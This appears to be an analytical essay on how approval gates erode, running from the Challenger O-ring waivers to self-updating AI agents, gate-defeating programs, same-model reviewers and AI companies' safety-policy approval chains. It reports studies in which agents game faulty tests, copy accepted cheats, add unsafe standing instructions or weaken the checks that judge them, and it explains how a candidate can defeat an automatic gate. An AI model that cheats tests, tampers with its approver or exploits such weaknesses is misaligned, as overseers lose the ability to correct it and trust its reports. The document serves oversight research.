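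- **December 1982.** NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted that the secondary ring might not work once pressure bent the joint. The shuttle's own requirements called for a backup, so officials signed a waiver the following March, less than a week before the next launch.
- **March 1984.** After more damage, engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, and Marshall called the erosion "acceptable" on the strength of this 5% margin.
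- **April 1985.** A primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and apparently never sealed. The secondary ring held, but it was damaged too.

After the last of these discoveries, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

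The wording of the reviews changed along with the standard. According to an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, the reviews called erosion "acceptable" in March 1984, "allowable" by September 1984 and "within experience base" a year later. Each damaged ring added to the experience with which reviewers compared the next one. In December 1985, reviewers at the final review before a launch heard that the previous flight had had no anomalies, although both of its nozzle joints had eroded.

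Safe landings were weak evidence that all this was reasonable, though they made it seem so. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. Even if every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the first 24 flights would have had an 8% chance of all ending safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared relying on past successes to playing Russian roulette.

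Information about the boosters went from Thiokol through as many as four boards at Marshall before a final review at NASA headquarters. But each board mostly saw what the one below chose to pass on, and Mulloy himself briefed several of them. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis warned that cold weather made leaks more likely, but it reached headquarters as a one-page summary that did not mention temperature. None of the review briefings that the Commission examined mentioned the launch constraint. Five days before *Challenger* flew, staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed, so that flight did not even have a waiver on record.

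Extra layers of approval therefore added much less protection than you would expect from their number. But a shortage of information was only part of the explanation. The Commission concluded that a detailed briefing at headquarters in August 1985 should have been enough to require a fix before the next flight.

### Did the managers know?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" breaking rules to meet a schedule, but the documents convinced her that NASA had consistently followed its own procedure. Engineers would find a sign of danger, officially acknowledge it, study it, accept the risk and fly again. The accepted risk then became the standard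 for judging the next sign. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan says that behavior outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation."

If Vaughan is right, honest people who follow the approval process can still gradually weaken the protection it is supposed to provide. But there are good reasons to doubt parts of this account.

Not everyone saw the damage as normal. Marshall engineers called the joint design "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo. In July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a failure could cost lives. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals, but told the Rogers Commission that he had not said so "to the right people." Engineers objected again the night before the launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. This looks at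 least partly like a failure to listen to the engineers.

Psych Safety summarizes Vaughan's finding as nobody having broken the rules, which is also hard to accept. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall apparently did not. *Power to Explore*, a history of the center, notes that the Commission thought managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) likewise treats the disaster as both an ethical and an organizational failure. An explanation based on culture can understate individual responsibility.

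The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 seems to support Vaughan. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights before a piece fatally damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003) described both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents as normalization of deviance. But *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, so it is not independent support for her view.

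The rising limits are well documented. Vaughan's critics mostly dispute how much the managers understood, which matters for choosing a remedy. Comparing each change with the original standard helps people who have lost sight of it, but managers who knowingly accept the risk need someone who can overrule them.

### When every update passes the test

An agent can also get worse while every measurement its gate takes improves. Moser and colleagues prove this with a simple model of a self-updating agent. The agent's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, but the gate can wait only a fixed time for each answer, so it counts only the tasks the agent solves quickly. The gate accepts an update whenever this visible score rises, and it always measures that score correctly.

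Suppose there are six tasks, and the original agent solves all of them, but too slowly for the gate to notice. Each update speeds up one task and gives up on another:

| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Visible score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

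The gate correctly measures an improvement in every round, but the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. The same construction works for any even number of tasks.

No adversary is needed, because an engineer honestly trying to make the agent faster could propose all three updates. Unlike the proposals in the same paper's impossibility theorems, these updates do not hide anything or respond to the gate's decisions. A hundred reviewers using the same time limit would all approve them. Comparing the final version with the original would not reveal the problem either, because the visible score has risen from 0 to 3.

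The proof shows only that this can happen, and few companies would start with an agent that scores zero on their own test. The damage in this model is also limited, since every task solved quickly counts towards both scores and the true score therefore can't fall below the visible one. Other blind spots have no such limit. For example, if a company tests its biology classifier only on single requests, repeated retraining could improve the test results while making the classifier worse at recognizing a dangerous request spread over a long conversation.

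### Precedent among AI agents

Past approvals can also change what people or AI agents propose next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code specifically to get past a test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that wrote such code anyway were cheating.

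In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. It is hard to say how many of them were copying, because the same model cheated in 6% to 44% of cases with no cheat in view, depending on whether its instructions mentioned that passing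 code would be accepted.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission and shows them how to cheat. A rejected cheat still shows them how, which would explain why rejection only partly protects against cheating. The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest teammate posted one, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

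The effect was far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit carried over to a new problem mainly within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference from the control group mostly disappeared.

These agents were writing code, so the results apply more directly to proposers than to reviewers. An AI system that drafts changes to safety rules might learn from the record which kinds of loosening get approved, and it might reword proposals that were rejected. The evidence about reviewers is more encouraging. The same model that cheated readily when writing code caught nearly every cheat when reviewing, so a model that copies a bad precedent is not necessarily a bad judge of one. But Vaid did not test whether reviewers become more lenient after reading many earlier approvals,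 as NASA's reviewers seem to have done.

A company could reduce the risk by giving reviewers its full audit trail and showing proposers only part of it. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops them from spreading. But honest proposers would lose a useful source of lessons.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

The most direct remedy for a moving reference point is to compare every proposal with a fixed baseline as well as with the current rule. The formula from Gong and colleagues that appeared earlier can do this. By itself, Δr compares the measured risk, r, of each version with that of the one before it, just as the reviewers did. But the evaluator J\* and the test environment E\* stay the same throughout, so the intermediate versions cancel when the company adds up the changes. For the five threshold rises, which take the classifier from version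 S₀ to version S₅:

Δr₀ + Δr₁ + Δr₂ + Δr₃ + Δr₄ = r(S₅; J\*, E\*) − r(S₀; J\*, E\*) = 13% − 3% = 10 percentage points

The cancellation fails if the test changes between reviews. Suppose that after each rise, someone decides the newly permitted requests were not so harmful after all and replaces them in the file with ones the classifier still blocks. The measured miss rate would then return to 3% before the next review, and every review would show a rise from 3% to 5%.

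A fixed test gradually becomes less useful. People find new ways to phrase dangerous requests, and a file from two years ago will not include them. Developers may also tune the classifier to the file, so that it does well on those 100 requests and worse on others. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping the old tests when adding new ones, and running both on some of the same versions. If the current classifier misses 13% of the old file and 18% of a new one, the five-point difference comes from the files, not the classifier.

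The baseline may also have been wrong. If 0.50 was always too strict, comparing everything with it will make sensible corrections look like erosion. The company then needs a way to adopt a new baseline, but doing so is also an obvious way to hide earlier loosening. Adopting a new baseline should require at least as much approval as the largest loosening it would erase from the count.

Even a good baseline can miss interactions if the company applies it to one gate at a time. In the earlier example, the classifier and the filter each looked tolerable when tested separately. Testing the whole system with both changes would reveal the 3.9%. Gong and colleagues list the safety of combined updates as an open problem because the combinations multiply much faster than anyone can test them.

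### Caps, expiry dates and deeper tests

A company can turn the comparison into a limit by capping the total loosening. For example, it might let the ordinary panel approve changes until misses reach five percentage points above the baseline. The first two threshold rises would use four of those points, and the third would have to go to someone more senior.

Any cap is somewhat arbitrary. It can block a valuable change because less valuable ones came first, and teams may come to feel entitled to use whatever remains under it. Enforcing the cap also requires a large enough test. With only 100 requests on file, the company could not reliably distinguish a four-point increase from a six-point one in the requests that people actually send.

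NASA's experience suggests that control of the cap is the more serious weakness. The erosion of 0.171 inches was nearly twice the calculated maximum and should have stopped the flights. Marshall instead blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, raised the pressure and told headquarters the problem was closed. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty protecting the rings, and the share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose. A cap is much more likely to hold if the people who reach it cannot raise or waive it themselves.

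Expiry dates suit exceptions that are supposed to be temporary. If the company raises the threshold to 0.60 for 90 days while it retrains the classifier, the threshold then returns to 0.50 automatically unless someone makes a new case for keeping it at 0.60.

However, renewals take up reviewers' time. If a company grants two three-month exceptions a month and always renews them, after a year it will have 24 in force and eight renewals to review every month. Reviewers with that many renewals will probably start approving them out of habit. Mulloy's six waivers had much the same effect as an exception that expired after every flight, and each renewal seems to have made the next one easier. Limiting the number of renewals and requiring new evidence for each would help. Automatic expiry can also cause harm, for example by suddenly blocking researchers who have come to rely on the looser setting.

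None of these measures would catch the losses in the six-task example, because they all depend on what the test can detect. To catch such losses, Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the routine test short and occasionally repeating it with a larger budget. If the gate allowed enough time for the slow answers, its results would show the score falling from 6 to 5 in the first round.

Deeper tests require more resources, and harm can build up between them. A fixed schedule also lets proposers time their changes around it, and Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the losses could grow if proposers did this. Random timing is harder to exploit but can leave long gaps. If each update has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a deep test, there is a 12% chance that none of the next 20 updates will trigger one. The company could test at random and also after every tenth update. It should also keep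 the intermediate versions so that, if a test finds a problem, it can find out when the problem began.

Someone also has to act on the test results. In 1985, Thiokol tested how well the O-rings sprang back at different temperatures. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F, it had not recovered after ten minutes. Thiokol sent the results to Marshall that August, but the Rogers Commission found that several of NASA's most senior shuttle officials never learned of the company's concern about cold. *Challenger* launched the following January with its O-rings at an estimated 31°F. A company that pays for deep tests should decide beforehand which results will trigger an automatic return to an earlier version, and who will hear about them.

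## Changes proposed by the AI system itself

In the threshold example, people proposed every change. Some AI agents now draft changes to their own instructions, tools or training, and these changes could weaken the gate meant to restrain them. The usual protection is to let the agent propose changes but not approve them.

### How an agent updates itself

A self-updating agent proposes a change, a test measures its effect, a gate accepts or rejects it, and the agent keeps it if it was accepted. Keeping a bad instruction is more serious than giving a bad answer on one task, because the instruction can affect every later task that uses it.

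Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues built a gate of this kind in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026). When an agent fails or gets stuck, it writes a new rule for itself. The gate then replays up to three sessions in which something went wrong and up to two in which something went well. It accepts the rule if a score on at least one failure rises by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no score on any replayed session falls by that much. The agent cannot edit the gate, the scoring system, the stored sessions or the record of past decisions.

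In 16 test runs, the gate rejected 383 rules after replaying sessions. Of these, 211 (55%) helped with the problem that had prompted them but made something else worse. A gate that checked only the original problem would have accepted all 211. Some of these rejections may have been false alarms, because agents behave a little differently each time and the researchers did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result. They also assumed that the agent was not trying to get around the gate. Even so, ordinary attempts at improvement seem to cause enough damage to justify an outside check.

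### Changing the test

A change to the test that judges an agent's updates is more dangerous than other changes because it affects which later updates are accepted. Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful updates a year and its test wrongly accepts one in ten, so about one gets through. If that update is a bad rule for formatting reports, the agent formats reports badly. If it makes the test accept half of all harmful updates, about five of the next ten will get through, and one of those may weaken the test further.

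Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, likewise treat the part of an agent that decides which self-edits to accept as a safety concern distinct from its current behavior. They also describe how an agent could become dangerous without changing that part, by altering how it learns so that human corrections have less and less effect on it. It would keep passing tests of its behavior while becoming harder to fix. Reviewers could look for this by giving the old and new versions the same corrections and comparing how much each changes. The argument is mostly theoretical, supported by a small synthetic study.

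The governing principle is that an update must not be able to alter its own approver. Gong and colleagues apply this to changes in the checking procedure, as mentioned earlier. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, would also put the powers to grant permissions and undo changes where the agent cannot modify them. They present this as an inference from known failures that still needs testing. The concern is practical, because agents in several experiments have gamed or tampered with the tests used to judge them.

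The principle has to cover everything the verdict depends on. If an agent can edit the file of known harmful requests used to test a biology classifier, it still controls the verdict, even if it cannot edit the pass mark.

An approver that nobody can tamper with may still accept bad updates if its evidence is bad. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some of an agent's test tasks used website security certificates that no recognized authority had issued. The agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further updates on clean tests. The instruction disappeared in a run with tests that explicitly penalized the insecure code. Protecting the original tests from editing would not have prevented the problem, because the agent never needed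 to edit them.

### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Moser and colleagues prove that no fully automatic gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else when candidates may depend on the gate's verdict. Their Theorem 1 uses a deliberately simple setting:

1. Treat every agent as a computer program. An agent scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
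2. The gate, V, is also a program. It examines the current agent, *p*, and a candidate replacement, *q*, and always stops with a verdict: 1 to accept or 0 to reject.
3. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0. Its score is 0, so any candidate that scores 1 is a real improvement.
4. Build *q* so that it runs the gate on itself and then proves the verdict wrong. If V(*p*, *q*) = 1, it outputs 0. If V(*p*, *q*) = 0, it outputs 1.

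Either verdict is then a mistake:

| Gate's verdict on *q* | Output of *q* | Is *q* an improvement? | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | Wrong approval |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | Wrong rejection |

In step 4, *q* needs a copy of its own code to run the gate on itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that such a program exists, even though the definition looks circular. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as at least one program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to a much older result, Rice's theorem, and that their main contribution is applying this mathematics to self-improving agents. They also provide a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

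The theorem also applies to a committee of automatic reviewers. Suppose nine AI models each return a verdict, and an update goes ahead only if all nine accept it. A single program could run the nine models, apply the voting rule and output the result, so the committee is still one gate. The candidate that defeats it runs the whole committee and then does the opposite of its verdict. The same is true of majority voting and any other rule a computer can apply. More reviewers can still reduce ordinary mistakes, but they cannot eliminate mistakes on every possible candidate.

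Randomness does not help either. If a gate tossed coins and gave the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, another program could try every possible sequence of tosses and accept the candidate if at least half led to acceptance. With three tosses, it would try eight sequences and accept if at least four led to acceptance. This program would always be right, which Theorem 1 rules out, so the original gate cannot exist.

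Keeping the gate's code secret is more useful, because a proposer without the code cannot deliberately build *q*. But a candidate that defeats the gate still exists, and the proposer might find it by accident or by learning from past verdicts. Explaining every rejection to an AI proposer helps it predict later rejections.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Limits on testing restore a guarantee. Suppose the gate gives every candidate 60 seconds and counts only what it does in that time. The troublesome *q* can do the opposite only after the gate has finished testing it, which cannot happen within its own 60 seconds, so it runs out of time and scores 0. Moser and colleagues prove that if the gate also limits how many proposals it considers and how long it waits for each one, it can find an improvement whenever the proposals include one and never accept anything else.

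This guarantee covers only the score the gate measures. That score can rise with every update while the agent gets worse, as in the six-task example.

A company can also restrict what the agent may change. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that under fixed limits, some self-modifying systems stay within the class of systems that the original verification covered. It does not claim that a reliable test exists for arbitrary self-modifying software, and an update can stay within the limits without being an improvement.

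Another option is to let the gate reject some good changes. The theorem rules out a gate that makes neither kind of mistake, but a gate that rejects some improvements can avoid wrong approvals entirely, for example by requiring a formal proof that each update is an improvement. In the theorem's setting, such a gate would miss infinitely many real improvements, but that might be acceptable for a biological weapons filter. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how to formally prove that a new classifier will stop the people it needs to stop.

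The theorem does not cover a gate that requires human approval, because a computer cannot run such a gate by itself. The person can still be wrong, however. If the safety engineer signs whenever an AI reviewer recommends approval, the process accepts exactly the same updates as the AI reviewer alone, so the theorem applies. A proposer that could predict a person's decisions could also exploit them in much the same way.

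Theorem 1 is a worst-case result, showing that for any automatic gate, at least one candidate defeats it. Adding that candidate to a list of exceptions creates a new gate, which another candidate defeats. The theorem does not show how often such candidates turn up in practice. A gate that wrongly approves one harmful update in a million fails the theorem's standard, as does one that wrongly approves half of them, but a company should care a great deal about the difference. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a claim that an automatic gate is perfect, but better gates are still worth building.

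### An agent that writes its own tests

Three recent designs try to prevent an agent from controlling the approval of changes it proposes. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI research agent that can propose changes to its "genome", which includes its prompts, tools, skills and notes. The agent cannot write to its "kernel", which contains the scoring programs, the spending limits and the gate that judges changes to the genome.

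That gate checks that a proposed change affects only the genome and at most 12 files. It then tests the new version on two sets of tasks. The change passes if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the gate holds the change for a person to review. This is sensible, because a sudden large gain may well come from a broken test.

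The agent also writes evaluators, the programs that score its answers to research problems. Normally a new evaluator stays inactive until a person approves it. In autonomous mode, three automatic checks replace that person:

- The kernel runs the evaluator on cases with known answers.
- A fresh agent tries to construct wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, and the kernel replays each attempt.
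- Another agent, which never sees the evaluator, writes its own program to check the final result.

The third check comes after the search for an answer, so only the other two can stop a bad evaluator from being used.

Ganesan tested this mode in three runs that together cost $27.42. In the first run, the second check found that the agent was trying to beat an out-of-date record. The agent's source gave the largest known code of a certain kind as 215 words, but someone had already published one with 223. Without the check, the system would have rediscovered a public result and reported it as new.

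In the second run, the agent searched for a sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order) with as few comparisons as possible, but it accidentally wrote the scoring scale backwards. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored about 0.45, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored about 0.36. None of the three checks caught this. The kernel had confirmed that the evaluator gave the expected values, but not that better answers scored higher, and the auditing agent read the scale as its author had intended. No search found a better network, so the mistake did no harm.

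Ganesan had made the same mistake when setting up a chip-design task by hand, but noticed it before any agent started work. A person and an AI model can evidently overlook the same problem, and three differently designed checks can all miss it.

There is much less evidence about the gate for changes to the agent itself. It has evaluated only one change that the system derived from its own experience, a set of four notes about how to do research. The notes raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but doubled the cost, so the gate rejected them. This shows that the cost limit works, but not whether the gate would stop a harmful change. All the research results came from the original version of the agent.

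### A test the improver cannot edit

Soni's runtime, which tightens its own policy automatically but needs a person to loosen it, has a stricter gate for changes to the agent's abilities. Soni gives that gate five invariants, or rules that must hold at all times:

- It adopts a change only after a verified gain and an adversarial test.
- The part that proposes improvements cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
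- People can reverse any adopted change in one step.
- The tests behind an adoption cannot all be old ones.
- The decision depends on externally verified answers, not the model's own confidence.

A program checked all five rules on all 72 possible inputs to a simplified model of the gate. To test whether the program could detect failures, Soni also built five deliberately broken versions of the gate, one for each rule, and the program caught them all. An approval panel could likewise test its checking tools on gates it knows to be faulty.

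Soni also ran the gate on real hardware. A small model's accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20% to 70% after the model adopted a strategy it had proposed itself. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. On tasks that a capable model could already do, the gate approved no changes.

Proposers may label a loosening as a tightening, so the policy part of the runtime works out the direction from the change itself and ignores the proposer's description. In one demonstration, the runtime lowered the risk score that triggers a notification from 0.80 to 0.59, and applied the change automatically because it was a tightening. Working out the direction is easy for a single number but much harder for a retrained classifier.

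The 72-input check is exhaustive only for the simplified model. It does not cover the learned components that score risks or generate answers, and Soni says that showing containment in the specification does not verify the full program. The accuracy gain comes from one run with particular models. Soni planned a standing challenge for outside attackers but reported no results from it.

### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

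Separating the proposer from the approver becomes harder when an agent can copy itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to spend 100 units and creates two successors that inherit the same permission. Each successor passes its individual check, but together they can spend 200. Approval rights can multiply in the same way. If an AI reviewer's copies inherit its vote, a rule that requires two approvals may count the same reviewer twice.

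Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger outside the agents that records what each version may do. Copies have to divide the original's permissions between them, so the two successors might get 60 and 40 units. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger activates the new one and shuts out the old one in a single step, so that a crash cannot leave both in use. Cancelling a version's permissions also stops all its descendants, unless an independent authority grants them new ones.

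Rolling back to an earlier version restores the software but not the permissions it once had. If an agent has used 70 of its 100 units, returning to yesterday's version leaves it with at most 30. A rollback should not restore old approvals either, because they may rest on evidence that people have since found to be wrong.

The ledger also bans self-certification. A certifier must be under different control from the proposer, so an agent cannot create a second account or a copy of itself to approve its update. This is a good test of who controls the decision, but it does not test judgment, because two copies of the same model controlled by different people would count as independent even if they made identical mistakes.

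The prototype gave the expected verdict on all 32 test decisions in each of two software setups. It also passed tests with 16 simulated crashes and 32 different orderings of competing requests. Zhu and Wang then repeated the decisions around modified versions of two public agent systems. They prove that the protections hold in general, but only if every relevant action goes through the ledger and nobody can forge an identity. The prototype did not check who was making a request or use cryptographic signatures, so its tests do not show that it could keep out an impostor. The design does not cover merging several versions into one.

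### The same model on both sides

All three designs limit what an agent can do to its approver, but this does not make the approver independent. If both use the same model, they may still make the same mistakes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns of a "self-confirming loop" when one agent proposes, evaluates and endorses a change using overlapping evidence. The paper's support for this is a simulation, with no data from real agents. Gong and colleagues add that even a different verifier may share the proposer's blind spots.

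Shared mistakes matter more here than on an ordinary panel, because the harmful ideas that reach the reviewer are mostly ones the proposer failed to identify as harmful. Suppose a model generates 100 harmful ideas, identifies 80 as harmful and proposes the other 20. By the earlier formula, a reviewer with the same 20% error rate would approve 4 of the 20 if its errors were independent of the proposer's, and about 10 if the correlation were 0.4. If the reviewer were a fresh copy of the same model and the correlation were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would approve about 17.

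*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers the most direct evidence. It tested reviews of 30 documents and pieces of code, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Having the same model review the work in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced it, barely helped. These reviews scored 28.6% on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

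Using a different model for one of two reviews seemed to help more. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come largely from using a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

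Song also acknowledges gaps in the records of the same-model reviews and excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. Planted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own errors, in which case the experiment would understate the problem of self-review.

Different models can have quite different weaknesses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders of AI agents' work. On average, only 16.1% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is more encouraging than most of the results in the section on AI reviewers, but the percentages are not error correlations. If two models each erred independently on 20% of cases, both would be wrong in about 11% of the cases where at least one was wrong.

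A separate approver is worthwhile even when it runs on the same model as the proposer. It can stop an agent from approving its own update, and a fresh session can keep the proposer's arguments from influencing the review. But I wouldn't count it as a second independent opinion without measuring how often the proposer and approver make the same mistakes. Where possible, the approver should rely on something other than a model's opinion, such as the new classifier's results on known harmful requests that the proposer has never seen.

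A company can also check whether the approver is favoring risky changes. Gong and colleagues suggest keeping the rejected proposals and measuring the risk of every proposal with a separate, fixed test. Suppose an agent proposes ten new versions of the biology classifier, which miss an average of 4% of known harmful requests, and the approver accepts three that miss an average of 6%. With only ten proposals, the approver could have chosen worse versions than average by chance, but if this kept happening, the company should look for a flaw in the approver's test.

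## Who approves rule changes at AI companies

AI agents can already draft changes to their own tools, but people still decide what goes into AI companies' published safety frameworks. How much protection this gives depends on who can stop a change. A reviewer with a vote or veto may be able to, but a decision-maker can go ahead despite an adviser's objections.

Suppose the safety engineer in the threshold example only advises the product manager instead of having to approve changes. At the earlier error rates, the product manager alone approves 20% of harmful changes, and the engineer would object to 48% of those. If the objections were binding, 10.4% of harmful changes would get through. If the manager heeds only half of them, about 15% would. Advice can therefore stop as many harmful changes as a veto or none at all, depending on how often the manager follows it, and a company's written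 procedure doesn't show how often that is.

### The approval chains

Anthropic's main rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own approach to the most severe risks, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Each document has its own procedure for changes:

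| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | No list | Seven named roles or groups |
| Who advises | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group | Legal department runs the process with other staff |
| Who decides | Board | CEO or someone the CEO designates | Nobody named |
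| What happens if the board does nothing | The change fails | The change stands | Unclear |

The last row matters because directors are busy. Anthropic's Board must act before a change can take effect, while OpenAI's must act to undo one. As with the silent reviewers discussed earlier, treating inaction as consent lets more harmful changes through.

The Anthropic column comes from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version in early December. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Trust is a small group of outsiders whom the company has tried to keep free of any financial interest in its success.

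The trustees choose their own successors. They can't veto a policy change, but they appoint directors, and the original plan was for them to choose a majority of the Board by 2027. If the Board kept ignoring the Trust's advice, the trustees could eventually change its membership. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic does not completely separate the people who propose rule changes from those who approve them. The CEO is one of the two proposers and, as a director, also sits on the Board that approves the changes. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop and deploy models, and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. Reading an ambiguous rule more loosely can have much the same effect as amending it, but the Board does not have to approve interpretations.

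OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives one person much more power. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The CEO or a designated deputy then decides, and can do so without the group's involvement. OpenAI states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, so someone who objects too often can lose the seat.

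A change to the framework also goes through the same process as a decision to release a model. If a model fails a requirement shortly before launch, the company can improve the safeguards, delay the launch or relax the requirement, and the same person chooses among these options. Anthropic's arrangement is better in this respect because the officer who approves a launch needs the Board's approval to change the policy.

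OpenAI's Board can review the CEO's decisions, reverse them and order a different course. Directors also have the formal power to replace a CEO. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. After that experience, a board may hesitate to overrule a CEO on a minor rule change.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is less clear. It has a section headed "Update and approval process" but doesn't identify who approves updates. Perhaps the CEO does, as under the other framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the Head of Preparedness are among those who may propose an update. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are required. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight". OpenAI publishes material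 changes and its reasons within 30 days of an update, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule for up to a month.

The two documents also define the worst risks differently. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other document's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Moving a commitment from one document to the other can therefore change what it covers and who has to approve the next edit.

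The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company has since revised, relied on internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council. These councils would review and approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous capability. That is separate from approving changes to the framework itself, which even a council that reviews responses well may never be asked to do.

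### Anthropic's revisions

Since 2023, Anthropic has required its Board to approve rule changes after consulting the Trust. The changelog gives reasons for most revisions but doesn't include how the directors voted or what the Trust advised, so readers can't tell whether anyone disagreed.

In one early revision, the directors gave up one of their own checks, which weakened the approval chain. Until October 2024, the policy relied on tests specified in advance, which the Board was supposed to approve. Anthropic then replaced them with a general requirement to make the case that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand, which is a sensible objection to the old procedure.

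The May 2025 footnote on insiders, the hard case discussed at the start, came with a more detailed argument. The security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model that could help them make biological weapons. Anthropic reasoned that this threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards across many requests) than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they add little to the total risk. Theft was mostly irrelevant to the other threat the standard covered, an AI system sabotaging the company's research from within.

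Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it. The company activated the standard later the same month. His criticism is mainly about timing, which does look bad, because the argument about jailbreaks would have been just as good several months earlier. An innocent explanation is that people don't read a security standard closely until they have to certify that they meet it. But approvers should be most suspicious of an argument for loosening a rule, even a good one, when it arrives just as the company needs the change.

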